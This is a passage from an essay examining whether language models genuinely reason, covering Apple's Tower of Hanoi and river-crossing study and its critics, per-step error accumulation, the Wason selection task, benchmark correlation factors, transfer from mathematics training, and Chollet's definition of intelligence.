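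| Puzzle | What the solver must do | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of n discs to another peg, one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one | 2ⁿ − 1 |
| Checker jumping | Make n red and n blue checkers on a line trade places by sliding and jumping, never moving backward | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River crossing | Take n actors and their n agents across in a small boat; no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there | 11 for three pairs |
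| Blocks world | Rearrange stacks of blocks into a given order | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks |

The researchers compared the reasoning and ordinary versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, with its ordinary model, V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini. Each model attempted each size of puzzle 25 times, and a program checked every move. One illegal move made the whole attempt a failure.

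On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary versions did at least as well as the reasoning versions and used fewer tokens. The reasoning versions often found the solution early, then kept exploring wrong ones. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the extra text helped, and the right solution tended to appear late, after several wrong ones. On the hardest puzzles, the accuracy of both versions fell to zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at about eight discs.

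Two other findings attracted more attention. The reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles got harder, but near the point of collapse they began to write less, even though most were far below their length limits. When the researchers put an algorithm for the puzzle in the prompt, so that the models supposedly only had to follow it, performance still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

The pattern of mistakes was also odd. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make more than 100 correct moves with ten discs, yet it failed before move 50 with twelve. It almost always solved the five-disc puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but could not solve the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings may be rare on the web, so the models may have seen few of them in training. This explanation fits Kambhampati's hypothesis well.

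### Replies to Apple

The first widely read reply was *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025). According to its acknowledgments, Claude Opus wrote most of it. It pointed out that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles were impossible, because six or more pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three people. Apple had therefore marked models down for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those cases from their revised paper, but noted that the models had mostly failed at three pairs, which is solvable.

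Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of room, or had stopped to save space. In one replication, a model had written that it would stop listing moves to keep its answer from getting too long. But at Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, the solution for eight discs takes about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen accepts that the collapse came too early for the token limit to explain it, and suggests that models choose to stop early. But a decision to stop wouldn't explain an illegal move, and with eight discs the first wrong move typically came around the 40th or 50th of 255.

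Lawsen then asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves. The models were very accurate, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that they had the algorithm in some form, but it is weak evidence against retrieval, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses. Shojaee and colleagues make a similar point when they explain why they didn't allow such tools. A teacher who asks for an integral to be done by hand knows that software can do it, and wants to find out whether the student can.

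The finding about supplied algorithms is weaker evidence against reasoning than it seems. The models probably knew the Tower of Hanoi algorithm already, so putting it in the prompt gave them no new information. Shojaee and colleagues anticipated this and repeated the test with checker jumping, which is less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied for checkers is a search that tries each possible move and backtracks at dead ends, without specifying which move to make next. A person following it by hand might fill pages with failed attempts, so the model still had a great deal to do.

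After these criticisms, the best evidence left in Apple's study is that the models failed on puzzles with short solutions. They failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, and the checkers puzzle with four checkers on each side, which takes 24. Solutions this short should give careless errors little chance to build up.

However, a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better on the river crossing in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025), which used only solvable versions. It had little trouble with a two-person boat, which Apple used for three pairs. With a four-person boat, it solved the puzzle for 100 pairs. That solution takes 197 crossings but is simple, because two pairs can cross together and one pair can row back, repeating until everyone is across. Few people can have written out the full list of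 crossings for a model to copy. The model had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where very few sequences work.

So the failure at three pairs was a limitation of the models Apple tested, not necessarily of other reasoning models from the same year. But Gemini 2.5 Pro also failed on the Tower of Hanoi at around eight discs. It still failed when the researchers split the task into short stages, each starting from where the last one ended. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, moving discs back and forth legally without ever finishing.

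### One mistake in a thousand

Splitting the task into stages shows that the length of a single answer wasn't the problem, but the model still has to make every move correctly. If its accuracy on each move is p, and mistakes are independent, its chance of a perfect solution with n discs is:

P = p^(2ⁿ − 1)

Suppose it gets 99.9% of its moves right.

| Discs | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
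|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

Someone who understood the puzzle perfectly and applied the same rule every time, but slipped once in a thousand moves, would also show this collapse. Each added disc roughly doubles the number of moves, so even with a small, steady error rate, the chance of solving the puzzle without a mistake falls steeply.

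DeepSeek's R1 solved the eight-disc puzzle 18.2% of the time in Apple's study, which on these assumptions means it got about 99.3% of its moves right. The formula then predicts a success rate of 43% with seven discs and 3% with nine, and R1 did collapse at nine. Shojaee and colleagues reject this kind of explanation because R1 also collapsed when they set the temperature to zero, which removes the randomness from its choice of tokens. But a model that always picks its most probable token can still pick a wrong one, so that test doesn't rule out accumulated mistakes.

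A sudden collapse is therefore poor evidence of retrieval. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on nine puzzles and found abrupt drops in performance across the puzzles, although Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro were exceptions on the river crossing puzzle. The paper treats an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching, because it assumes that a system that really follows an algorithm would get worse gradually. But the formula above, which the paper includes, gives an abrupt drop in either case.

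The formula does not explain several of Apple's findings. At 99.9% accuracy, a model would solve an 11-move river crossing 99% of the time. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point with twelve discs as with ten, but Claude's came much earlier with twelve. It also does not explain why a model would write less as the puzzle gets harder.

A model's error rate isn't constant over a long task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gave models the plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they only had to carry out the steps. Their accuracy on each step still fell as the task went on, and they made more mistakes once the text contained their earlier ones. Larger models were also affected by their earlier mistakes, but letting models write out their thinking reduced this effect. The study also notes that small gains in accuracy on each step let models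 complete much longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has an even chance of completing about 690 steps without a mistake, and at 99.99% this rises to about 6,900 steps.

Errors can also cluster at particular moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave newer models, including o4-mini and GPT-5.2, the best strategy for two of Apple's puzzles. In one series of tests, they asked for each move separately, showing the model only the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to twelve discs, o4-mini was wrong at most 8% of the time at any step. That error rate is too high for a long solution, but a majority vote among several answers at each step would nearly always be right.

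In checker jumping, by contrast, most moves caused almost no errors, but with twelve or more checkers on each side, o4-mini got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. GPT-5.2 had the same problem with fifteen. Voting doesn't help when a model usually makes the same mistake, because the wrong move gets the most votes. The difficult moves differed between models, so the difficulty didn't come from the puzzle itself.

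This is better evidence for the critics than the collapse Apple reported. Someone applying the strategy in the prompt should find positions that call for the same kind of move about equally hard, while a model relying on resemblance to positions it had seen might find some much harder than others. But the models could often recover. o4-mini never solved the puzzle with thirteen checkers on each side when it predicted one isolated move at a time, but it succeeded 76% of the time when Pushkin and Abbé had it predict eight moves ahead and combined its overlapping predictions. Looking ahead probably helped because a wrong move leads to positions that don't fit the strategy. The models seem to have learned the rule unevenly, but they also seem able to use its consequences to correct some of their mistakes.

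Sébastien Bubeck's claim that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem Apple found would be important if confirmed. He gave Quanta Magazine no results to support it and said it would be interesting to run the tests again. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google whose laboratory had published findings similar to Apple's, told the magazine that people want a system that applies an algorithm reliably, whatever they call it.

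### Problems nobody had solved

A model can't retrieve the solution to a problem that no one has solved, so research mathematics is a harder test for the retrieval hypothesis than any puzzle with a known answer.

The unit distance problem is to find the greatest number of pairs among n points on a flat surface that can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured that, as points are added, the greatest possible number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. To refute him, OpenAI's model had to show that some arrangements have more such pairs than his conjecture allows. Outside mathematicians checked its proof, so the evidence that the result is correct doesn't depend on OpenAI.

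The evidence about how the model found the proof depends on OpenAI. Quanta Magazine describes the model as solving the problem in one shot. When the magazine asked whether anything outside the chain of thought had helped, such as the proof checker Lean, Bubeck replied that humans don't use Lean when they reason. OpenAI released only a rewritten summary of the chain of thought, so outsiders can't see how many ideas the model tried or where they came from.

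Other systems have had more help, and some of their results are less clearly new. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus relies on Lean to check its work. DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao also used AI to try to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 problems in several branches of mathematics. A rediscovered solution could have been in the training data, and so might the main ideas of an improved one, though not the full solution.

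Successes are also much more likely to be announced than failures. If a company tries a thousand open problems and solves one, the public may hear only about the one. This makes it much harder to judge how reliable the system is, but it matters less for judging whether the model reasoned when it succeeded, since mathematicians also fail at most of the open problems they try.

Kambhampati could say that the model assembled the proof from known techniques. He doesn't dispute the achievement, and responded to it by saying "we are in wondrous times". But each step of a proof must follow from what comes before, so resembling other proofs isn't enough, and one invalid step can ruin a long proof of something new. If approximate retrieval can produce such a proof, it includes much of what mathematicians do when they combine known methods to prove something new. The hypothesis would then no longer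 be an alternative to reasoning. To keep it as an alternative, Kambhampati would need to say in advance which problems are too far from the training data for the model to solve, because moving the inference horizon after each success would make the hypothesis impossible to test.

*The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* (Tanswell and Berg, 2025) argues that even if a language model reliably produces correct proofs, we can't trust it to have settled on the same concepts as human mathematicians. The argument is based on a paradox about following rules that Saul Kripke drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein. Any finite list of correct sums fits both ordinary addition and another rule that matches addition on every sum in the list but gives different answers for larger numbers. A model's past successes therefore don't show which rule it has learned.

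The paradox was originally about people, and a mathematician's past sums don't show which rule she follows either, so Tanswell and Berg have to explain why it is worse for models. It may be worse because people have similar brains and learn from one another, while a network might generalize in ways no person would. The shortcut of removing the red shape is a small example. Still, their worry is about how far to trust a proof because of its source. They discuss Kenny Easwaran's idea that a proof should convince an expert who considers each step, without relying on anything outside the proof. An expert who checks the unit distance proof this way doesn't need to know what concepts the model had. Tanswell and Berg reply that a model's proofs are harder to check than a human's, which seems plausible for long proofs that no one has fully worked through.

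### What uneven performance shows

The same technology can thus prove a new theorem and lose track of a children's puzzle. *Deflating Deflationism* considers whether failures of this kind show that a model lacks an ability. The paper imagines a student who does well on her own tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor would reasonably suspect that she had memorized the answers. Applied to a model, the reasoning is:

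1. If a model has an ability, it should do well on every type of task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at one of those tasks.
3. So we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes.

This argument is more cautious than the one at the start of this section, since it lowers our confidence that a model has the ability but doesn't prove that the ability is absent. How much a failure should lower our confidence depends on whether something else could explain it. For example, models have struggled to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word as a few tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", instead of individual letters. Their failure is therefore only weak evidence that they can't count.

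People's failures can also be systematic. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people say two, although they know that the ark was Noah's. Language models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle. A boy and his father are in a car crash, the father dies, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate. That boy is my son!" The usual answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Some models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother died.

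*Deflating Deflationism* suggests that both mistakes come from linking a question too quickly to a familiar answer. If so, the people and the models were retrieving answers, at least on that occasion. But nobody concludes that the people can't reason about the ark, because they usually correct themselves once someone repeats the name. The same test works for models. If a model still names the mother after a user points out that she is dead, answering too quickly no longer explains the mistake.

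Critics also have to decide how new a question must be before it tests reasoning. Changing the names in a familiar problem may not be enough, since a model could match the rest to examples it has seen. But if a question must be unlike anything in the training data, people would often fail a comparable test too. They do better on familiar versions of a problem, and even their creative work depends heavily on imitating and recombining what they have seen. *Deflating Deflationism* says that critics ought to be able to specify how much novelty they require, though it calls the question of where to set the threshold murky.

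People who claim that models can't follow a rule must also say exactly which ability is missing. "Solving the Tower of Hanoi" could mean being able to choose the next move from any position, or writing out all 255 moves for eight discs without a mistake. The models Apple tested failed at the second. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI, welcomed the study in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM, but conceded that many people also fail with eight discs. He answered that people invented computers to get such things right. That is a fair complaint about an expensive product, but if failing with eight discs showed that a model can't follow a rule, it would show the same about those people.

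## Narrow skills and general reasoning ability

A model that could solve the Tower of Hanoi with any number of discs would still not satisfy every critic. It might have learned puzzles, mathematics and programming as separate skills, much as a person can learn to type and to swim. The argument goes like this:

1. Genuine reasoning is a general ability.
2. Language models are strong mainly in subjects where training could supply checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming.
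3. So language models have a collection of narrow skills and don't genuinely reason.

"General" reasoning can mean breadth across domains (subject matters such as number, space or other people's motives). A phone with a calculator, a chess program and a map has some breadth, though the chess program can't use the map's output. Generality can also mean transfer, as when a student learns proof by contradiction in geometry and later uses it to refute an alibi. Or it can mean combination. A host who wonders whether her guest will arrive before the roast burns has to combine facts about the train timetable, the oven and the guest's habit of dawdling in one inference. Rothschild's domain-general reasoning covers breadth and combination.

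None of the accounts of inference discussed earlier requires any of these. Ana's conclusion that the shop was closed would be an inference even if she could think only about shops. The first premise makes more sense as a claim about an ability, since people who ask whether models reason often want to know what else they can trust the models with. But a standard for that ability should at least be one that people meet.

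### Four cards

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason devised a puzzle that looks easy. Four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other, lie on a table showing A, K, 2 and 7. The solver has to work out which cards they must turn over to find out whether a given rule about the letters and numbers is true.

If a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The 2 can't break it, because the rule doesn't say what has to be behind an even number. Wason and Philip Johnson-Laird reported in 1970 that only 4% of participants chose A and 7, while 46% chose A and 2, and 33% chose A alone. *The Wason Selection Task* (Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird, 2017) analyzed hundreds of later experiments and confirmed that people tend to overlook one of the cards that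 could falsify the rule. The 7 matters for the same reason that the unlit window mattered to Ana, but people see this at once with the window and miss it with the card.

In 1982 Richard Griggs and James Cox gave students in Florida a rule of the same form: if a person is drinking beer, the person must be over 19. Each card stood for a drinker, with a drink on one side and an age on the other, and the four cards showed beer, Coke, 22 and 16. About three quarters of the students correctly chose the beer and the 16. None of them solved a version with letters and numbers.

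If people simply applied a rule of logic to any subject, changing the subject should hardly affect their answers. *On selecting evidence to test hypotheses* summarizes sixteen theories of the selection task, based on ideas ranging from formal logic to content-specific rules and probabilities.

InThinking, a teaching website, describes a study by Roy D'Andrade in which participants played store managers checking that every receipt over $30 had a manager's approval. Nearly 70% chose the right cards. They more likely relied on a general grasp of how permission works than on memory, since few can have managed a department store. InThinking, however, takes the result as support for the idea that the students just remembered cases of underage drinking.

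Leda Cosmides, an evolutionary psychologist, proposed in 1989 that the mind has a specialized mechanism for detecting cheaters, people who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. She invented a culture with the rule that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. When her story said that only married men had tattoos and only they were allowed to eat cassava root, about three quarters of participants chose correctly. When the rule only described what different men ate, about a fifth did, although the rule was equally unfamiliar.

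This is good evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation, but weaker evidence for a cheater detector. People also do well with the rule that anyone clearing up spilled blood must wear rubber gloves, even though nobody gains by breaking it. Jerry Fodor raised the more basic objection that the two kinds of puzzle set different tasks. People checking drinkers take the rule for granted and look for someone breaking it, whereas people checking letters have to find out whether the rule is true. If he is right, no special mechanism is needed to explain the difference in scores.

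### One ability, unevenly applied

Other psychologists think people have a general ability to test a rule but don't always use it. *50 years of the selection task* (Khemlani, 2018) presents a theory of this kind, which Ragni, Kola and Johnson-Laird tested on 228 experiments. On this theory, people pick the cards that match the rule, here the A and the 2, when they rely on intuition, and look for counterexamples when they deliberate. A 16-year-old with a beer is an easy counterexample to imagine, which would explain why the drinking version is easier.

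*The Wason Selection Task* also uses statistics to eliminate rival theories. Many of these theories assume that people decide about each card separately. The researchers simulated each experiment 10,000 times on that assumption and found that real choices were more patterned than the simulated ones. Only two of the remaining theories predicted how often people made each selection, and of those, the one Johnson-Laird and Wason proposed in 1970 fit better. Johnson-Laird was evaluating his own theory, so it matters that other psychologists have disputed the result.

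The usual answers may not even be errors. According to *Optimal data selection*, people are looking for informative evidence, as a Bayesian would, and by that standard the most common choices are rational. Suppose a doctor suspects that a certain mushroom always causes a rash. In a town of 1,000 people, 10 have eaten the mushroom and 20 have a rash. If she is right, half the people with a rash have eaten it, compared with about 1% if the two are unrelated. So she would learn a lot by asking people with a rash, who correspond to the 2. Among the 980 people without a rash, who correspond to the 7, either none or about 1% have eaten it, so she could ask dozens of them and learn almost nothing.

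Her strategy is sensible because mushroom eaters and rashes are both rare. With four cards on a table, the participant could just turn over the 7, so the Bayesian account works only if people apply an everyday habit to a puzzle it doesn't suit. It seems plausible to me that people do this with most puzzles psychologists set.

These theories differ on whether people have many specialized mechanisms or one general ability, and experiments haven't settled the question. But under any of them, a person's success depends heavily on the subject and the setting. A critic who requires equal performance on every subject would have to conclude that most people can't reason about conditionals.

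### Noticing that an old solution fits

Transfer is no easier for people. In experiments published in 1980, Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak used a problem by the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumor that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy it would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would harm neither. How can a doctor use rays to destroy the tumor without destroying the healthy tissue?

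The doctor can aim several weak rays at the tumor from different directions, so that they reach full strength only where they meet. Only about 10% of people found this solution unaided. Gick and Holyoak had other participants first read a story about a general attacking a fortress. A large force would set off the mines on the roads, so he sent small groups down many roads to arrive together. About 30% of these participants solved the tumor problem, and about 75% did when the experimenters suggested using the story.

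Most of them could therefore apply the general's method to medicine, but fewer than half of those who could noticed on their own that it was relevant, even though they had read the story only minutes earlier. In a later study, Gick and Holyoak found that people transferred the method more readily after comparing two stories that used it, presumably because this drew attention to what the stories had in common.

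A language model's failure to transfer a method to a new problem is equally ambiguous. If the model solves the problem once the prompt mentions the method, it could already use the method but did not select it unprompted. This would be a weakness, but people have it too.

### Believable conclusions

Content also influences people's judgments about arguments that someone else has already laid out. Consider this syllogism:

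- All judges are educated.
- Some educated people are rich.
- So some judges are rich.

The conclusion is probably true, but it doesn't follow, because the rich people might all be in other professions. The mistake is easier to see when the premises are "all blicks are drans" and "some drans are red."

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022) compared people and models on three kinds of problem. Both were fairly reliable at judging whether one simple sentence followed from another, and content made only a modest difference. Both were biased by how believable the conclusion was when they judged syllogisms. Both also did better on the Wason task when the rule was realistic.

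The models in this comparison predate reasoning models, so we can't infer from it how large the effects are now. As with the eight discs, a mistake that people also make doesn't show that a model lacks the ability to reason. But similar mistakes can have different causes. A model learns from text written by people who make these mistakes, and the drinking-age puzzle is in many textbooks, so the model could have picked up the pattern of human errors without the process that produces them in people.

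### Why scores rise together

The second premise is that models are strong mainly where training supplied checkable answers. Yet models' scores in mathematics are closely related to their scores in other subjects, whereas we might expect little relation if their skills were entirely separate. According to Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, the median correlation between models' rankings on two tests is 0.79 when the tests are in the same category and 0.68 when they are in different ones.

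Psychologists have known a similar fact about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a common factor, g, for general intelligence. To estimate how much of the variation one factor can explain, suppose that every pair among k tests has the same correlation, r. A standard method, principal component analysis, then gives the first component this share of the total variation:

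share = (1 + (k − 1) r) / k

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found an average correlation of 0.79 between pairs of twelve tests across 96 model configurations. The first principal component explained 79% of the variation in scores. That component would explain about 8% (1/12) if the tests were unrelated, and 81% if every pair correlated at exactly 0.79.

Other studies find something similar. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports 90%, but for only 19 models and five tests. Krakauer gives 40–60% as typical for people, so models look more general than people by this measure.

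There are reasons to discount the comparison with people. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) also found a stronger common factor than is usual in people, but warned that the tests may have been too similar and therefore declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI analyzed a broader collection of tests and found that the first component explained about half the variation, which is within the human range.

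A common factor can also reflect something other than a common ability. Rich countries tend to have good hospitals, fast trains and fine orchestras because they can pay for all three, even though each takes different skills. Epoch AI describes two possible worlds in which AI models' scores on different tasks would rise together. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to train each one because customers want them all.

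Newer models are better at most things, which is enough to produce much of the correlation. In Zhu's data, a model's release date accounted for about half of the variation in the common factor. Removing its effect lowered the factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6% on a slightly different measure, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true drop could be zero.

Small departures from a single factor may be more informative. Epoch AI found a second component that was high for models that were good at carrying out tasks on a computer but poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague recognized this as the profile of Anthropic's Claude models, hence the "Claudiness" in the title. Epoch AI takes this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world because the profile matches Anthropic's apparent priorities, but the component was only borderline significant.

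Zhu tried to predict each model's score on one test from its scores on the other eleven. For four tests meant to resemble paid work, an overall average explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The gain disappeared with a different family of statistical methods, which made worse predictions overall. Krakauer reports a larger change, with the common factor's share falling from 92% to 64% as reasoning models arrived, but the second figure is based on four models and is very weak evidence.

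The number of factors also depends on the method. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a study that found only a general factor with one by Ryan Burnell and colleagues that found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modeling. Even *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which assigns each model a single number, acknowledges that one model may be better at programming while another is better with images. A single number is a useful summary, but it can hide these differences.

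### What else improves after training on mathematics

Training experiments are a better way to distinguish narrow skills from general reasoning ability, because researchers can improve one skill and see whether others change. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 models trained to reason. They divided each model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. A model that improved by 50% in mathematics and 10% on other tasks would score 20%. Most of the models that had become good at mathematics failed to transfer the improvement to other tasks.

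The training method made a large difference. Huan and colleagues trained two versions of one model, Qwen3-14B, on the same mathematics problems. They trained one to imitate a larger model's written solutions and the other by reinforcement learning, with a reward for correct answers. Although the reinforcement learning version was trained only on mathematics, its score on a programming test rose from the original model's 29.7% to 40.6%, while the imitation version's score fell to 21.9%. On a test of following instructions, the original model scored 69.2%, the reinforcement learning version 70.0% and the imitation version 42.3%.

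Its overall index of about 80 for other reasoning tasks, which suggests nearly complete transfer, comes mostly from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose from 10.7% to 65.4%. Without ACPBench, the average relative gain on these tasks falls from about 148% to 26%. A later study measured the same original model at 54.3% on ACPBench, so much of the rise probably came from how Huan and colleagues gave the test.

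That later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used reinforcement learning to train two models, Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 14.0 | 25.2 | 17.4 | 21.8 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
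| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen and Gemma both improved at mathematics. The same training made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming, as expected, but also raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics exam from 33.1% to 46.2%. Its ability to follow instructions declined further.

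Cheng and colleagues explain these results by separating the choice of a strategy from its execution. In their mathematical model, training makes the strategies that worked in practice more likely on new problems as well, while keeping their relative popularity from before. In the limit, the chance of choosing a strategy that works on a new task becomes:

P(after) = P₀(favored and works) / P₀(favored)

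P₀ is the probability before training, and a favored strategy is one that the training problems supported most. The same training can help on one problem and hurt on another. Suppose that before training, a model would choose algebra for a new problem 30% of the time, exhaustive search 20% and pattern-spotting 50%, and that training favored algebra and search equally. If only algebra works on the new problem, the chance of choosing it rises from 30% to 30/(30 + 20), or 60%. If only pattern-spotting works, the chance of success falls from 50% to zero.

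The proof relies on idealized assumptions, but the researchers also examined Qwen's output. On 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. A language model identified the strategies from the text, so the exact figures depend on how it classified them.

However, a model's score can fall without a loss of ability. In the same study, versions of both models that had learned by imitation scored zero on a science test. They probably retained some scientific knowledge, but may have given answers in the wrong form or used up the 4,096 tokens the test allowed before reaching an answer.

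Larger models aren't necessarily better at transferring skills to other subjects. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that training on mathematics helped with unfamiliar mathematics but didn't readily carry over to programming, science or logic. The largest models, with 14 billion parameters, got worse at a type of logic puzzle as training continued.

If reasoning were a single general ability, Qwen's work with tools should have improved along with its mathematics, but it didn't. The skills don't seem wholly separate either, since practice in mathematics helped with programming and practice in programming seems to have helped with mathematics. The leading commercial models are much larger than these and could transfer skills between subjects more or less than they do. I suspect some strategies are shared across subjects and others aren't, which is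 roughly what Gick and Holyoak's results suggest about people.

The argument's conclusion wouldn't follow even if its second premise were entirely true. A student who had studied only mathematics would also be strong mainly in mathematics. Her teachers couldn't conclude that she was unable to reason about other subjects, because she hadn't practiced them.

### Jagged performance

Two recent studies of the most capable systems suggest that checkable answers explain only part of the unevenness. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. This fits the second premise well, because a program can check whether code runs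 but not whether a study answers its question. However, the study covered only two papers, and many good human engineers would also make poor researchers.

Persuasion doesn't fit the premise so well. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations of real money. Changing someone's mind has no answer key, so this ability can't come only from the kind of training that made models good at mathematics. It could still be a product of training, because developers also train models on human ratings, which may reward persuasive writing. Persuading someone can also require combining facts about the subject with a sense of what the listener cares about, although a canned appeal sometimes works.

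Researchers call a system's performance jagged when it is excellent at some tasks and poor at others that seem no harder. People usually judge difficulty by what people find difficult. A seven-year-old can recognize her aunt in a crowd but can't multiply two eight-digit numbers, and nobody calls her abilities jagged, though they would look jagged if we judged difficulty by what a calculator can do.

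The common factor doesn't measure this kind of jaggedness. Suppose three models score 80, 85 and 90 in mathematics, and 5, 10 and 15 on children's puzzles. The two sets of scores correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all the variation between the models, yet every model does far better in mathematics than on the puzzles. To see whether models are more uneven than people, researchers have to give both the same tests.

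*A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) estimates four separate abilities for models and for groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, the best model scored 94.6% and experts in the subject scored 81.2%. Skilled people from outside the subject scored 22%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. On abstract visual puzzles, where most people score nearly perfectly, the best models had probably overtaken average adults but were still behind the experts.

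People's profiles are also jagged, but their shape differs from that of models' profiles. The researchers acknowledge that the science scores partly reflect how much a model can remember, and a model can remember more facts than any chemist without being a better chemist. The comparison is also uncertain. The researchers had scores for only 6% of the possible pairings of test-takers and tests, and needed strong assumptions to fill the gaps. In four of their ten runs, the best models were still below the average adult on the visual puzzles. Their data end in August 2026, and developers have released stronger models since.

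People and models have different profiles of ability, which matters in practice even if neither profile is smoother than the other. A manager who sees a new colleague prove a difficult theorem can assume that she could also move discs between pegs according to a simple rule, because people who can do the first can nearly always do the second. With a model, that assumption can fail, and what users have learned about one model's strengths may not hold for the next.

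## Whether reasoning that had to be trained still counts

Most people who try the Tower of Hanoi have never practiced on thousands of similar puzzles, but a reasoning model may have. Some critics conclude from this that the model isn't really reasoning. They may mean that it trained on the answers, that it trained on that type of task, or that it had to be trained to reason at all.

Some of these complaints are much stronger than others, as they would be if made against three students who get full marks on a geometry exam. Nora found the answers the night before and memorized them. Peter worked through 500 problems from earlier exams. Rosa couldn't follow a proof until a teacher spent a year showing her how.

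Nora is the only one whose preparation keeps her marks from being evidence of reasoning, though she may still be able to reason about geometry. Peter reasoned during the exam, unless the questions were so close to the old ones that he could copy his earlier solutions. But his marks are a poor guide to how he would do on an unfamiliar kind of problem. Rosa is reasoning, even though someone taught her to.

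Models should get the same treatment. GPT-4's perfect score on old programming problems was weak evidence of reasoning, because the model failed all the new ones. But Peter needed only 500 problems, and a model may need millions. The AI researcher François Chollet bases his definition of intelligence on this difference.

### Buying skill with practice

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence, because developers can produce skill by supplying enough built-in knowledge or training data. He describes a program that stores situations from a video game, each with a good response. In a new situation, it uses the response stored with the most similar one. With enough examples, this program could play any video game well, but more examples would never make it better at generalizing.

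He thinks people confuse skill with intelligence because the two go together in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have used a more general ability to learn it. The same inference fails for Deep Blue, the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, because its builders programmed it specifically for chess.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". In outline, each task contributes to a system's intelligence in proportion to

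skill reached × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knows before it starts, and experience is what it gets from practice. Generalization difficulty is how far the test goes beyond what the practice covered. If two students start with the same knowledge and reach the same level in French, the one who needed less practice is more intelligent by this measure.

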